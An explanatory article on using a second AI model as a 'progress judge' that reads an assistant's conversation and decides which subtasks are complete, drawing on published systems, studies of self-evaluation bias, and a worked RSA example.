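# Using a second AI model to watch an assistant's conversation and judge which subtasks are complete

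## What is a progress judge, and why use a second model for it?

A progress judge is an AI model that reads the conversation between a user and an AI assistant and decides, turn by turn, which parts of the user's task are complete. *Conversation Progress Guide* (Jeong, Shin and Jeong, 2025) describes a small system of this kind. Computer science students had to encrypt a short string with RSA, a public-key cipher, and none of them clearly knew how. The exercise had six steps: understand the method, multiply two primes, compute Euler's totient function, generate a public key, generate a private key, and encrypt the message. The students asked a chatbot running on GPT-3.5-turbo questions. A second model, GPT-4, compared each question and answer with written rules for the six steps, and when it found a step complete, a marker for that step appeared on a progress bar.

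In this case GPT-3.5-turbo is the *primary assistant*, the model that talks with the user and does the work, and GPT-4 is the *progress judge*. Each of the six steps is a *subtask*, a part of the task that can count as complete on its own. A subtask's *completion condition* is the written rule for that step, and its *verdict* is the judge's answer, such as met, not yet met or impossible. A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply, including any tool calls (requests to run a program or query a database). The *transcript* is the record the judge reads, which for some judges includes tool calls and their results and for others contains only the words.

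Nearly everything in the RSA exercise happens inside the conversation, so the transcript holds most of what a judge needs, though it can hardly show whether the student understood the chatbot's explanation of RSA. When the task is booking a flight, the *environment state* also matters, meaning what is in the airline's database regardless of what was said in the conversation. If the assistant writes that the flight is booked but the database holds no booking, that is a *false success*, and a judge that reads only the conversation may well pass it.

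### Three jobs that look alike

A progress judge works while the conversation is still going, so its verdict can be used to update a progress bar, tell the assistant what is missing or end the session. Most LLM judges (large language models prompted to grade another model's work) grade a run after it has ended. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), for example, verifiers grade 100 finished runs of a personal assistant, criterion by criterion, on requests such as "audit my subscriptions". The median run has 53 recorded events and 20 tool calls. Such a grader can see how the run ended, and no user is waiting for the result.

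The assistant's own to-do list is different again, because it is a working memory and a tick on it records only the assistant's opinion that something is finished. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested such records on simulated procurement projects in which a user calls for steps out of order, cancels some and mentions finished ones again. Without step-by-step reasoning, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B got 38% of the projects entirely right from the transcript alone, and 55% when a perfectly accurate checklist accompanied every turn. In one project, the checklist marked an insurance certificate as done, but the model booked it a second time. A ledger that the model wrote itself worked better than the accurate checklist, although nobody verified its entries. On a separate benchmark, where the model had to notice a cue in free text,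 the accurate checklist worked better than the ledger.

A to-do list can help an assistant get through the work, but it is weak evidence that the work is done. The state tracker that Zhang and colleagues built ignores prose and counts a step as done only once a valid booking for it exists.

Between the to-do list and the separate judge lies an arrangement in which a coordinating model tracks progress itself. The best-known example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system that Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe. A model called the Orchestrator directs four other agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. It keeps two records. The *task ledger* holds known facts, facts to look up or derive, educated guesses and a plan. The *progress ledger* is new each round, and the Orchestrator fills it in by answering five questions:

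- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making forward progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent get?

The Orchestrator adds one to a counter whenever it finds a loop or a lack of progress. When the counter passes two, it stops, considers what went wrong, rewrites the plan, clears the agents' contexts and starts again. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a successor system, still uses the progress ledger and asks the user to approve each new plan.

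The design is efficient because one call produces both the verdict and the next instruction, but the judgment is only partly independent. The Orchestrator does no browsing or coding, but it answers "is the request fully satisfied?" from the same context that holds its own plan. When Fourney and colleagues replaced it with a plain coordinator that only picks the next speaker, performance on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for assistants, fell by 31%. The replacement also removed the planning and the instructions, so the drop does not measure how much the progress tracking contributed.

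### Older roots

Before language models, telephone booking systems worked out from a conversation how far a task had progressed. A component for *dialogue state tracking* updated a form of slots and values after each utterance (departure city: Milan; day: unknown), and the system asked about any slots that were still empty. Completion was easy to define because designers had fixed the slots in advance.

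The *PARADISE* framework of 1997 used a form of this sort to measure how well a spoken dialogue had gone. It compares the values that came out of the dialogue with the values the scenario called for and computes

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the share of values that agree and P(E) the share that would agree by chance. If 80% agree and chance would give 25%, κ is 0.55 / 0.75, or about 0.73. The measure gives credit for partial success, and the correction for chance makes it possible to compare easy tasks with hard ones. PARADISE then combines κ with measures of the dialogue's quality and efficiency in a formula that predicts user satisfaction, as the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) explains. It has no way to register that one successful solution is better than another.

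For the design of their progress bar, Jeong and colleagues cite Brad Myers's 1985 paper on the importance of "percent-done" indicators in computer interfaces. A program copying 200 files can measure its progress by counting the files copied, but a conversation has nothing comparable to count, so its progress bar needs a judge.

### Does a model go easy on its own work?

The simplest option is to have the assistant judge its own progress, and assistants do check their work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) followed ten agents working at a computer's command line and found that they tried to verify a finished candidate solution 99.5% of the time, but many wrong results passed the check. When the check did expose an error, the agents repaired it in only 49% of cases on average. Agents also sometimes stop too early. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents chose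 to end 124 runs, and in 14 of these they had earned at least three quarters of the available reward but quit with time left and the task incomplete. A separate judge could help detect errors and decide when to stop, but it would not make the assistant better at repairs.

Experiments can test whether a separate judge does see more, and several report a number called AUROC. Suppose a judge scores five subtasks from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to be complete. The three that are complete get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the two that are not get 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing every complete subtask with every incomplete one gives six pairs, and the complete one has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6). The AUROC is that fraction, 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. Because only the order matters, halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged,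 and a judge with an excellent AUROC can still be far too confident.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest comparison. Models wrote patches for software bugs and rated each patch's correctness, and the projects' tests showed which patches worked. The patch stayed the same and only its place in the conversation changed. When a model's own patch appeared in a fresh conversation as something the user had supplied, the model's ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch one turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for failing patches. The drop disappeared with patches by another model, so a developer who tests a self-checking prompt on stored examples would not notice the problem.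 The study did not cover long sessions.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports similar evidence. Models often fail to correct errors in their own output, but correct the same errors when they come from an outside source. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across the models tested. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" into the output restored some of the missing corrections, which suggests that the models already had the ability to make them.

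Strictly, this is an argument for a second *context*, which could use the same model. *NavHarness* (2026), a system for agents that navigate through an environment, runs its completion check on the same model as the agent by default. The check receives views from the proposed stopping point, but not the agent's conversation or its closing self-assessment.

Other results show less benefit from reviewing in a fresh session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that are reported. A reviewer in a fresh session, with only the finished piece to read, scored 28.6%. A reviewer in the session that had produced the piece scored 27.1%, a difference that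 could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Only a repeated review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. The paper's first version had also reported that a fresh session clearly beat a single self-review, but Song narrowed that claim after re-examining the records and dropping one run whose origin nobody could confirm.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) give more reason for caution in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. For 100 difficult programming tasks, they asked a separate agent, built on the same model as the agent doing the work, how likely the work was to succeed. The separate agent gave one estimate from the task alone and another after seeing the finished patch.

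| Model | Predicted success, patch in view | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC with the patch in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the patch did not improve the estimates and may have made them worse, though with 100 tasks the differences between the two AUROC columns are not statistically significant. Estimates made during the work were no better. Confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

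These judges had a fresh context, like the one that reached 0.99 in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, but they performed close to chance. Their tasks were harder (the average change ran to 107 lines across four files), which may explain the result, but neither study tests this. The gap between the two studies is much larger than the gap between fresh and stale contexts in the Khullar experiment. Removing the assistant's conversation helps mainly when the judge can already tell good work from bad.

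### Does it have to be a different model?

Even in a fresh context, a model might prefer text written the way it writes. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias with eight recent models. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. The bias is the average rank an answer received from the other seven models minus the rank its own model gave it, so an answer ranked fourth on average by the others and third by its own model has a bias of +1. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, with a range from 0.32 (Qwen 3.8 27B) to 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Showing the judges which model had written each answer made little difference. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places,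 and did not clearly depend on the length of the conversation.

Results like these may have another explanation, which matters when choosing a judge. A model that picks its own wrong answer may not know the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the other model's answer just as often, self-preference doesn't explain its choice. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. The rest looked like uncertainty on hard questions.

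The models in that study were older, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and uncertainty is unlikely to explain everything that Ansari and colleagues found. An unsure judge should rank a strong model's answers closer to the middle of the list. Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers that the panel ranked best, yet as a judge it placed them 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, so some real self-preference probably remains. But deciding whether a subtask is complete is a different job from ranking eight answers, and uncertainty may matter more than self-preference there. A model that could not do a subtask will struggle to tell whether it has been done, even when another model did the work.

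Two practical arguments for a separate judge don't depend on bias at all. One is crowding. By Song's account, working sessions routinely pass 50,000 tokens (word fragments), while a review needs about 5,000, and models use long inputs less well than short ones. A progress judge gets only part of this benefit, because it has to read the conversation too. Its own instructions, at least, are short and arrive fresh each time. The other argument is that a separate judge can run in parallel. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an agent submits claims as it works, a verifier checks them in the background, and any refutation comes back with the agent's next call. The same agent attempted the same tasks with and without it:

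| Benchmark | Solved only with the verifier | Solved only without it |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (security) | 11 | 3 |

On one of the mathematics problems, the agent reached the same wrong answer with and without the verifier. When the verifier was running, it refuted the answer, and the agent corrected itself.

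### The case against

A separate judge adds expense and delay, and how much depends mainly on what it can look at. The agents in the study by Kaddour and colleagues explored the code before answering, which took about 13 steps and cost $0.23 per check. A version instructed to hunt for bugs took 23 steps and cost $0.52. Anthropic describes the cost as typically negligible for the /goal command in its coding tool Claude Code, where a small, fast model reads the conversation after each turn and calls no tools. Unlike the assistant, a judge of this kind can't open a changed file, so it has to rely on what appears in the conversation.

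That also limits how far the experiments above apply to a progress judge. The reviewers that did well in fresh contexts saw only a patch or a finished document, without the surrounding conversation. A progress judge reads that conversation, including every claim of success the assistant makes. It isn't biased by having written those claims, but it still has to avoid taking them at face value.

A judge can also do damage when its verdict leads to changes. *Vestrum* (2026) reports on auditors that re-examined every finished answer in two tests of agents' memory. One rewrote 82 of 120 answers, repairing 5 and breaking 9. Another changed 22, improving 2 and breaking 6, three of them by replacing a correct answer with a hedge. Narrower checks did better. One that compared each note with its source as the note was written repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined during development. A progress judge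 carries the risk of breaking answers if it sends the assistant back to work, but not if it only updates a progress bar.

The hardest objection to address through engineering is that models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make similar mistakes, especially when they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' errors become more similar as their capability increases. This is a problem for builders because the judge should be capable, but capable models are the most likely to miss what the assistant missed.

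In a follow-up experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested how much a different model adds in practice by giving the same 30 pieces to reviewers from other developers. GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 32.3%, not significantly above the 28.6% of the original model in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24.0%, numerically below even self-review in the original session. These results suggest that using a different model does not make up for weaker reviewing ability.

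Pairing reviewers gave a clearer result. One fresh review by the original model plus one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair beat two GPT-5.4 reviews by only about four points, which was not significant, so the gain may come more from using a stronger reviewer than from using a different one. These figures call for some caution because an automatic matcher did the scoring, nobody audited it by hand, and the 56.7% figure relies on one of the better runs. Even in that run, both models missed 65 of the 150 errors.

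## How does the second model decide that a subtask is complete?

A progress judge needs a list of subtasks and a completion condition for each one. In some systems, a designer writes the list in advance. In others, a model infers it from the user's messages or creates it by splitting up a fully written goal. The source of the list affects what the judge reads, what the system stores between turns, and what a positive verdict means.

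### Steps written in advance

The Conversation Progress Guide, the system behind the RSA exercise, has a fixed list: Jeong and colleagues wrote the six subtasks and their evaluation rules before any student sat down. They call the assistant the Task Agent and the judge the Progress Feedback Agent. The program stores each subtask as an object with three fields: a step value, a label and an "active" flag, which starts as false. A turn then runs like this:

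1. The student asks a question, and the Task Agent answers it with the previous five questions and answers as context.
2. The Progress Feedback Agent compares the new question and answer with the label of each subtask, using the evaluation rules. Where it finds a match, it returns that subtask's step value.
3. The progress bar reads the value, and the marker for that subtask appears once its flag is true.

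The student can finish the steps in any order, but the markers always follow the order of the list. When the agent decides that the student has reached the final goal, a window appears with the choice to stop or continue, partly in case the agent is wrong.

Jeong and colleagues don't report how accurate the judge was, for example by comparing GPT-4's verdicts with a teacher's, so we don't know how often it was wrong. This matters more here than it might elsewhere because they chose GPT-3.5-turbo as the assistant for its tendency to make errors, so that students would meet realistic difficulties. A judge in this position regularly sees answers that are on topic but wrong.

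### Goals inferred from the conversation

A designer can write a fixed list only if they know the task before the user arrives. Someone drafting an article with a chatbot makes up the requirements along the way and drops some of them. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat interface for this situation. A pipeline of three prompts to GPT-4o runs alongside the conversation, separately from the model the user is talking to.

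The *infer* stage extracts every clause in the user's latest message that is a question, request, offer or suggestion. For each clause, it returns the exact text, the type and a one-sentence summary of how to address it. For example, "You should make the story happy" is classified as a suggestion.

The *merge* stage takes two numbered lists, the old goals and the new ones, and produces a single updated list. A new goal *replaces* an old one that it contradicts, so a later request for a sad story should replace an earlier request for a happy one. The model *combines* similar goals and *keeps* unique ones. The output records which operation produced each goal and the numbers of the goals that went into it, so a user can trace what became of an earlier request.

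The *evaluate* stage compares one goal at a time with the assistant's newest reply. The model must classify the reply by whether it *confirms*, *contradicts* or *ignores* the goal. It also gives a one-sentence explanation and copies out phrases from the reply as evidence.

In OnGoal, "confirm" describes a single reply. If a story is happy in the third draft but gloomy in the fifth, the goal of keeping the story happy will go from confirmed to contradicted. Only the user can mark a goal as complete, which removes it from further evaluation. For OnGoal to judge completion itself, a developer would have to add a rule for closing goals, such as closing a goal once the latest draft confirms it and the user has moved on.

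Coscia and colleagues did not test the pipeline against expert labels. The ten people who used the full interface rated the infer stage 4.1 out of 5 for accuracy and the evaluate stage 2.9. One of them noticed the judge counting similar evidence as satisfying a goal in one place and as ignoring it in another. Ratings from ten people are weak evidence, but it is plausible that the infer stage is more accurate, because copying requests out of a message is easier than deciding whether a page of prose is persuasive.

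A model that infers goals can still go wrong if it reads too much of the conversation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), part of a line of work on what a model should see of its own conversation, tests this. A separate model, the analyzer, first writes a specification of the task from the user's messages alone. It then compares the assistant's earlier work with that specification and lists what was right and what went wrong. In one version, the system adds this analysis to the conversation before the assistant answers again. The table gives the share of problems the assistant then solved.

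| What the specification step could read | Mathematics | Code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages only | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| User's and assistant's messages | 40% | 11% | 8% |
| No analysis at all | 60% | 16% | 4% |

On mathematics and code, using an analyzer that had read the assistant's messages gave worse results than using no analyzer. The analyzer adopted the assistant's misreading of the task, and the comparison step then used that misreading as the standard. Instructing the analyzer to rely only on what the user had said did not eliminate the problem, so the system withholds the assistant's messages from this step.

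These results come from single runs on problems selected because the assistant usually failed them, and they measure the assistant's final answers, so they are only indirect evidence about the analyzer's verdicts. Still, the drops are large and all in the same direction. They suggest that a progress judge should work out what the user wants from the user's turns, and use the assistant's turns only to decide whether it has happened. OnGoal's infer stage already does the first part, since it takes the user's message as its input.

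Leaving out the assistant's messages is safe only when the user's messages specify the task by themselves. In ordinary chat they often don't, for example when the user refers back to something the assistant wrote. "Add a column to that query" doesn't define a goal unless the model can see the query. A judge could perhaps receive the query without the discussion around it, but the study did not test this.

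### A status for each part of a goal

Sometimes the whole goal is written down from the start, and the second model has to split it into parts and track them. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) present a method for this, *user goal state tracking*, in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*. They built it for simulated users, which are models that play the customer so that developers can test an assistant without recruiting people. A simulated user gets a written goal and tends to forget parts of it, so the tracker watches the customer's side of the conversation. The same method would also suit a model that judges the assistant's progress.

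First, GPT-4o divides the goal into parts, keeping the original wording where it can and trying to leave nothing out. It sorts the parts into five categories. "Book a flight" is a *task objective*, and "add one checked bag" is a *requirement* attached to it. "You prefer the cheapest available flight" is a *preference*. The *user profile* holds facts about the customer, such as where they live, and the *user policy* holds rules of conduct, such as revealing little about oneself. Mehri and colleagues split up 30 goals by hand and compared the results with GPT-4o's. About 98% of the parts GPT-4o listed were correct, and it found about 96% of the parts in the hand-made lists.

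After every turn, another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, updates the status of each part separately. It takes the part's description, the conversation and criteria for choosing between the statuses, and returns a status with a brief reason. The system stores the full set of statuses as the *goal state*, and the final goal state sums up the conversation.

Objectives and requirements start as *incomplete* and move to *attempted* and then *complete*. *Attempted* means that the user has made a sufficient attempt but cannot proceed because of something outside their control, such as a failure by the assistant. A trait such as being private can't be completed, so the other categories are marked *aligned* or *misaligned* instead. Profile and policy parts start as aligned and switch permanently to misaligned at the first violation. Preferences start as misaligned and become aligned once the user expresses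 them.

Ten annotators tracked 30 conversations by hand, and the statuses they assigned matched the model's in 85.7% of cases. Agreement was 91.1% for task objectives, 81.3% for requirements and 72.7% for policies, the lowest figure. These percentages don't include the correction for chance in the PARADISE formula, which could matter because every simulated user on the airline and retail tasks ended with more than 92% of its objectives attempted or complete. A judge that marked nearly everything as done might also have agreed with the annotators often.

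Mehri and colleagues count "attempted" as a success, which is fair when the question is whether the simulated customer did its part. A progress judge that used the same scoring would mislead people. If a customer tried hard enough to book a flight but the airline's system rejected the booking, the judge would count the subtask as a success even though the customer has no ticket.

Other recent systems divide the unfinished cases further. *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that handle several goals at once, labels every goal at every turn. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) tracks the objectives of simulated customers, as Mehri and colleagues do. *CarryOn* (2026), a method for choosing what a long-running agent should keep in its context, applies its statuses to conditions that must hold while the agent works.

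| System | Statuses |
|---|---|
| Mehri and colleagues | incomplete, attempted, complete |
| *ATOD* | not mentioned, open, pending, completed, failed, abandoned |
| *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* | not attempted, in progress, completed, failed, user error |
| *CarryOn* | open, satisfied, violated, unknown |

Extra statuses are worth adding when they lead to different actions. A refund that the bank has yet to process is pending, and the assistant should wait. If the user has given up on a hotel, the subtask is abandoned, and a progress bar that still counts it will never fill. "Unknown" is the most useful addition for a judge with a limited view, because the judge can choose it instead of guessing. But every extra status gives the judge another distinction to get wrong, and "open" is harder to tell from "pending" than done is from not done.

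### Matching a topic or checking a result

In all of these designs, the hardest part is the completion condition, which is only a few lines of text. The RSA exercise shows what can go wrong. The example below is an illustration, not taken from the students' conversations, and its numbers are far too small for real encryption.

The primes p = 3 and q = 11 have the product n = 33. Euler's totient of 33 is the count of numbers from 1 to 33 that share no factor with it. For a product of two different primes, it equals (p − 1)(q − 1), which here is 2 × 10 = 20. The public key is n together with a number e that shares no factor with 20, such as e = 3. The private key d must make e × d leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, so d can be 7, since 3 × 7 = 21. The message 4 is encrypted by raising it to the power e and taking the remainder after dividing by n. Since 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder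 of 31, the encrypted message is 31. Raising 31 to the power 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

When the student reaches the totient step, the assistant might give any of three replies. A *topic-matching* rule counts the step as complete if the conversation deals with Euler's totient function, while a *result-checking* rule does so if the conversation gives the correct totient for the n in use.

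| The assistant's reply | Topic matching | Result checking |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the next step needs Euler's totient, and gives no value | complete | not yet met |
| States that the totient of 33 is 32 | complete | not yet met |
| States that the totient of 33 is 20 | complete | complete |

The topic rule cannot separate the three replies, because all of them are about the totient. A worse problem is that if a student starts the conversation by asking how RSA works, most chatbots would reply with an overview that names every step. A judge that matches topics could then fill the whole progress bar before the student has calculated anything.

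The value 32 in the table is a natural mistake, since it would be the right answer if 33 were prime. It also shows why checking the final answer is no substitute for checking the steps. With a totient of 32, e = 3 is still allowed, and d becomes 11, because 3 × 11 = 33 leaves 1 when divided by 32. Encryption uses only e and n, so the message 4 still correctly encrypts to 31. A judge that looked only at this last step would pass the whole exercise, even though the student's private key doesn't work. Raising 31 to the power 11 and dividing by 33 leaves 31, when it should leave 4.

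A judge that checks the private key can still miss the error if it takes the totient from the conversation, because a private key of 11 is correct for a totient of 32. To catch the error, the judge has to recalculate the totient from the primes.

The Conversation Progress Guide seems to have used topic matching. Jeong and colleagues write that they picked GPT-4 to evaluate "the conversation topics" more precisely, and that the agent checks whether the conversation matches each subtask's label. But they also gave the agent detailed rules for every step, which may have required more than a match. Without accuracy figures, we can't tell how the agent treated a wrong value.

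Topic matching is defensible for some purposes because it gives a reasonable picture of what the conversation has covered. It works even when the phrasing is unexpected, and the judge doesn't need a correct answer to compare against or the ability to do the subtask itself. A marker based on topic matching should be labeled "discussed", because users will assume a step marked complete is correct.

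Most judges for assistants that use tools take the opposite approach. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of conversations that contain several requests, the judge runs once per subtask. It reads the request, the part of the conversation about it, the tool calls and the final answer, then returns true or false with a justification of one or two sentences. To pass, the answer must address the correct target, be usable and not seriously contradict what the tools returned. The prompt tells the judge to ignore how polished the tool use was. For example, a fluent answer about the right flight should fail if it gives the wrong departure time.

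Checking against tool results is stricter than checking against prose, but tool results can also mislead. *CarryOn* warns, in its instructions for labelling an agent's progress, that a successful tool response shows that the call returned successfully but does not automatically prove that the goal or all its side effects are complete. For example, a mail server can accept a message that later bounces.

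A more ambitious approach is to have a model continually reconstruct the environment's state. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), a language model infers from the conversation and tool calls what the system's records should now contain, and a judge uses that inferred state to decide whether the goal has been met. This lets the judge check results without access to the real database. Three annotators checked 50 of the inferred states, each taken immediately after a tool call, and by majority vote found 92% of them correct. But the inferred state can still be wrong, and the judge will treat any errors in it as facts.

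### Writing a completion condition

For the totient step, a usable condition might read: "The step is complete if the conversation gives a value for the totient of the current n, and that value equals (p − 1)(q − 1) for the current primes. A definition, or a formula without a value, does not count. If the primes change, the step is no longer complete." Most of this condition covers near misses, the cases on which two careful readers of a shorter condition would disagree.

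It also states a test instead of a specific answer. Either works for the totient, which has only one correct value once the primes are fixed, but more than one private key can be valid. The condition for the private key should be that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. "The private key is 7" would reject 27, which is equally valid because 3 × 27 = 81. Outside mathematics, "the user has a confirmed table for four on Friday evening" is likewise better than a condition that names the restaurant from the user's first message, unless the user insisted on that restaurant.

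The last sentence of the condition covers changes of mind. If the student switches to the primes 5 and 11, the totient becomes 40 and the earlier "completed" status is out of date. A judge that rereads the whole conversation each turn and decides afresh can catch this, but its verdicts may also change without good reason. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* describes a sensible compromise in which the tracker sees its previous statuses and must keep "completed" unless the conversation clearly shows that something undid or invalidated it.

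For a learning task, the condition must also specify who has to produce the result. If the assistant announces that the totient is 20, the student may have learned nothing. The condition should therefore be "the student states the correct value" rather than "the conversation contains the correct value", which requires the judge to tell the two speakers apart. The first RSA subtask, understanding the method, has no value to check. The judge could check it if the student had to explain, for example, why the private key must stay secret, but its verdict on an explanation would be less certain than its verdict on a number.

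Conditions can also require evidence. OnGoal's judge copies out the phrases that support its verdict, and CarryOn's labelling prompt requires short "receipts" that tie each claim to numbered steps. A simple program can check that a quoted phrase occurs in the transcript or that a cited step exists. It can't check that the phrase supports the verdict, but a person can do so much faster with the phrase in front of them. CarryOn also has a widely applicable rule that the model must not infer completion just because the next action would complete the task. For example, once e and the totient are known, finding the private key takes only one short calculation, but that step is incomplete until the calculation is done.

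Some cases will be doubtful however the condition is worded, so it helps to tell the judge which verdict to favour. Mehri and colleagues tell their judge to lean towards "aligned" when checking a simulated user against part of its profile, unless there is a clear contradiction or an obvious missed opportunity, because most turns give the user no occasion to show details such as where it lives. For subtask completion, it is usually safer to lean towards "incomplete". Marking a subtask complete one turn late does little harm, but marking it too early may persuade the user to stop.

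Finally, the designer has to choose how much of the conversation to give the judge along with the condition. The judge in ToolTurns receives only the part that belongs to the subtask, which keeps other requests from affecting its judgment. Those boundaries are known in a benchmark, but another model would have to identify them in a live conversation. The extract could also leave out information that the condition depends on. For example, the student may have chosen the primes ten turns before asking about the private key. Passing the relevant values along with the extract would solve that. Mehri and colleagues instead give the judge the whole conversation and instruct it to focus on the latest turn.

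When the condition is a calculation, as in most of the RSA exercise, ordinary code can do the checking. The model only has to extract the primes and the stated totient from the conversation, and the code can handle primes too large for a model to multiply reliably.

### How large should a subtask be?

Jeong and colleagues report that, after some testing, three to seven subtasks proved manageable, depending on the display. They give no data from those tests. Because the limit depends on the display, it reflects what fits on a progress bar more than what a model can judge. The range is a reasonable starting point for an interface, but it is not a finding about accuracy.

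Other systems define a subtask's size by its content. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, requires each subgoal to have one objective and need only one app, so copying figures from a spreadsheet into an email makes at least two subgoals. The tracker in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation* sets a lower limit. It creates one entry per objective, such as cancelling an order, and not one for each detail the assistant has to collect, such as the order number, which a customer wouldn't consider progress.

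One practical test of a subtask is whether it can be half complete. "Generate the keys" can be, because the student may have a public key but no private one, and the judge would then be wrong to mark it either complete or incomplete. Jeong and colleagues made the two keys separate steps. Mehri and colleagues address the same problem by listing requirements under an objective. "Book a flight" and "add one checked bag" get their own statuses, so the judge can record that the flight is booked but the bag has not been added. A progress bar could display only the objective, which would keep the list on the screen short while the judge checks the precise requirements.

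Splitting a goal into more subtasks can require more calls to the judge and makes it more likely that at least one verdict is wrong. If the judge makes a separate call for every subtask after every turn, a goal with 12 subtasks takes 120 calls over ten turns. If each verdict is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all the verdicts are right is about 74% with six subtasks and 36% with twenty. Errors in real conversations are unlikely to be independent, so these figures indicate only the direction of the effect.

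It is safer for the judge to test every open condition on every turn, because a user may attempt several subtasks at once. One participant in the RSA study, P7, put all the subtasks into a single prompt, and a judge that tested only the next step on the list would have fallen behind. The completion window appeared, and P7 later reported seeing it a few times without being sure what had triggered it. In OSWorld-Pro, which deals with computer use, an action can instead be matched only with the last active subgoal or the one after it. This rules out some implausible matches but assumes that the agent works through the list in order. At each step, the OSWorld-Pro judge also decides separately whether a subgoal is feasible, whether the agent is progressing towards it and whether it is complete. With large subtasks, the judgement about progress can show that the agent is advancing during long stretches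 in which it finishes nothing.

### Tasks that resist division

Jeong and colleagues limit their method to tasks with a goal and a more or less linear series of steps. They expect a system like theirs to give feedback only on the final outcome of creative writing, and they consider open-ended conversation unsuitable. Casual conversation has no goal to complete, so a progress bar would be meaningless. A short story does have an end point, but its stages are hard to define, and the writer may throw out the first half after finishing the second.

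In such cases, OnGoal tracks qualities of the text. In its study, participants wrote an article for two imaginary bosses, one who wanted informal, conversational language and one who wanted formal, technical language. Goals like these never reach a point of completion, because each draft meets them to some degree, and a revision that meets one better can meet the other less well. The statuses of Mehri and colleagues suit these goals better, because a tone of voice is treated as a preference, which is aligned or misaligned, and only objectives and requirements become complete. A judge that counted "stay under $500" as a subtask would mark it complete before the user had bought anything.

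OnGoal also evaluates each goal against the whole reply, which doesn't suit a request to make only the second paragraph more formal. Coscia and colleagues leave such local goals to future work. Subjective goals are a further problem because the judge and the user may interpret them differently. One participant described "fighting the LLM" over what the article should be. The judge can be right about a totient when the user is wrong, but a goal about the tone of the user's own article is met only when the user thinks it is, so the judge can do little more than predict the user's opinion.

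Investigations are also hard to judge because their steps aren't known in advance. When someone is trying to find out why a program crashes, the result of each test determines what to test next. A fixed list of subtasks would either be too vague to check ("find the cause") or soon be wrong. The list has to grow during the conversation, as it does in OnGoal, so the share of subtasks completed can fall even when the work is going well.

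## What happens after the judge gives its verdict?

A verdict has an effect only when the surrounding program acts on it. If the program only updates a progress bar, the assistant's behavior doesn't change. The program can also steer the assistant by rewriting its instructions, giving it a reason to keep working, blocking an action or ending the session. The verdict's accuracy matters more when it has a stronger effect on the assistant.

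### Taking finished objectives off the list

*Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. The system, built by Hippocratic AI, phones patients for routine conversations that don't involve diagnosis. A call to someone with congestive heart failure has about a dozen objectives, such as reviewing medications, asking about chest pain and asking whether the patient is sleeping on more pillows than before. Calls often last more than 20 minutes and patients are allowed to change the subject, so the primary assistant can easily lose track of which objectives it has completed.

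A second model, the *checklist specialist*, reads the conversation while the primary assistant is working and determines which objectives are complete. The program then rebuilds the assistant's prompt, dropping the finished objectives and adding pending ones from a queue. This keeps the prompt manageable even when the script is a long health questionnaire. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the assistant to follow a list that changes during the call by making each of its replies in the practice conversations a separate training example, with the prompt as it stood at that moment.

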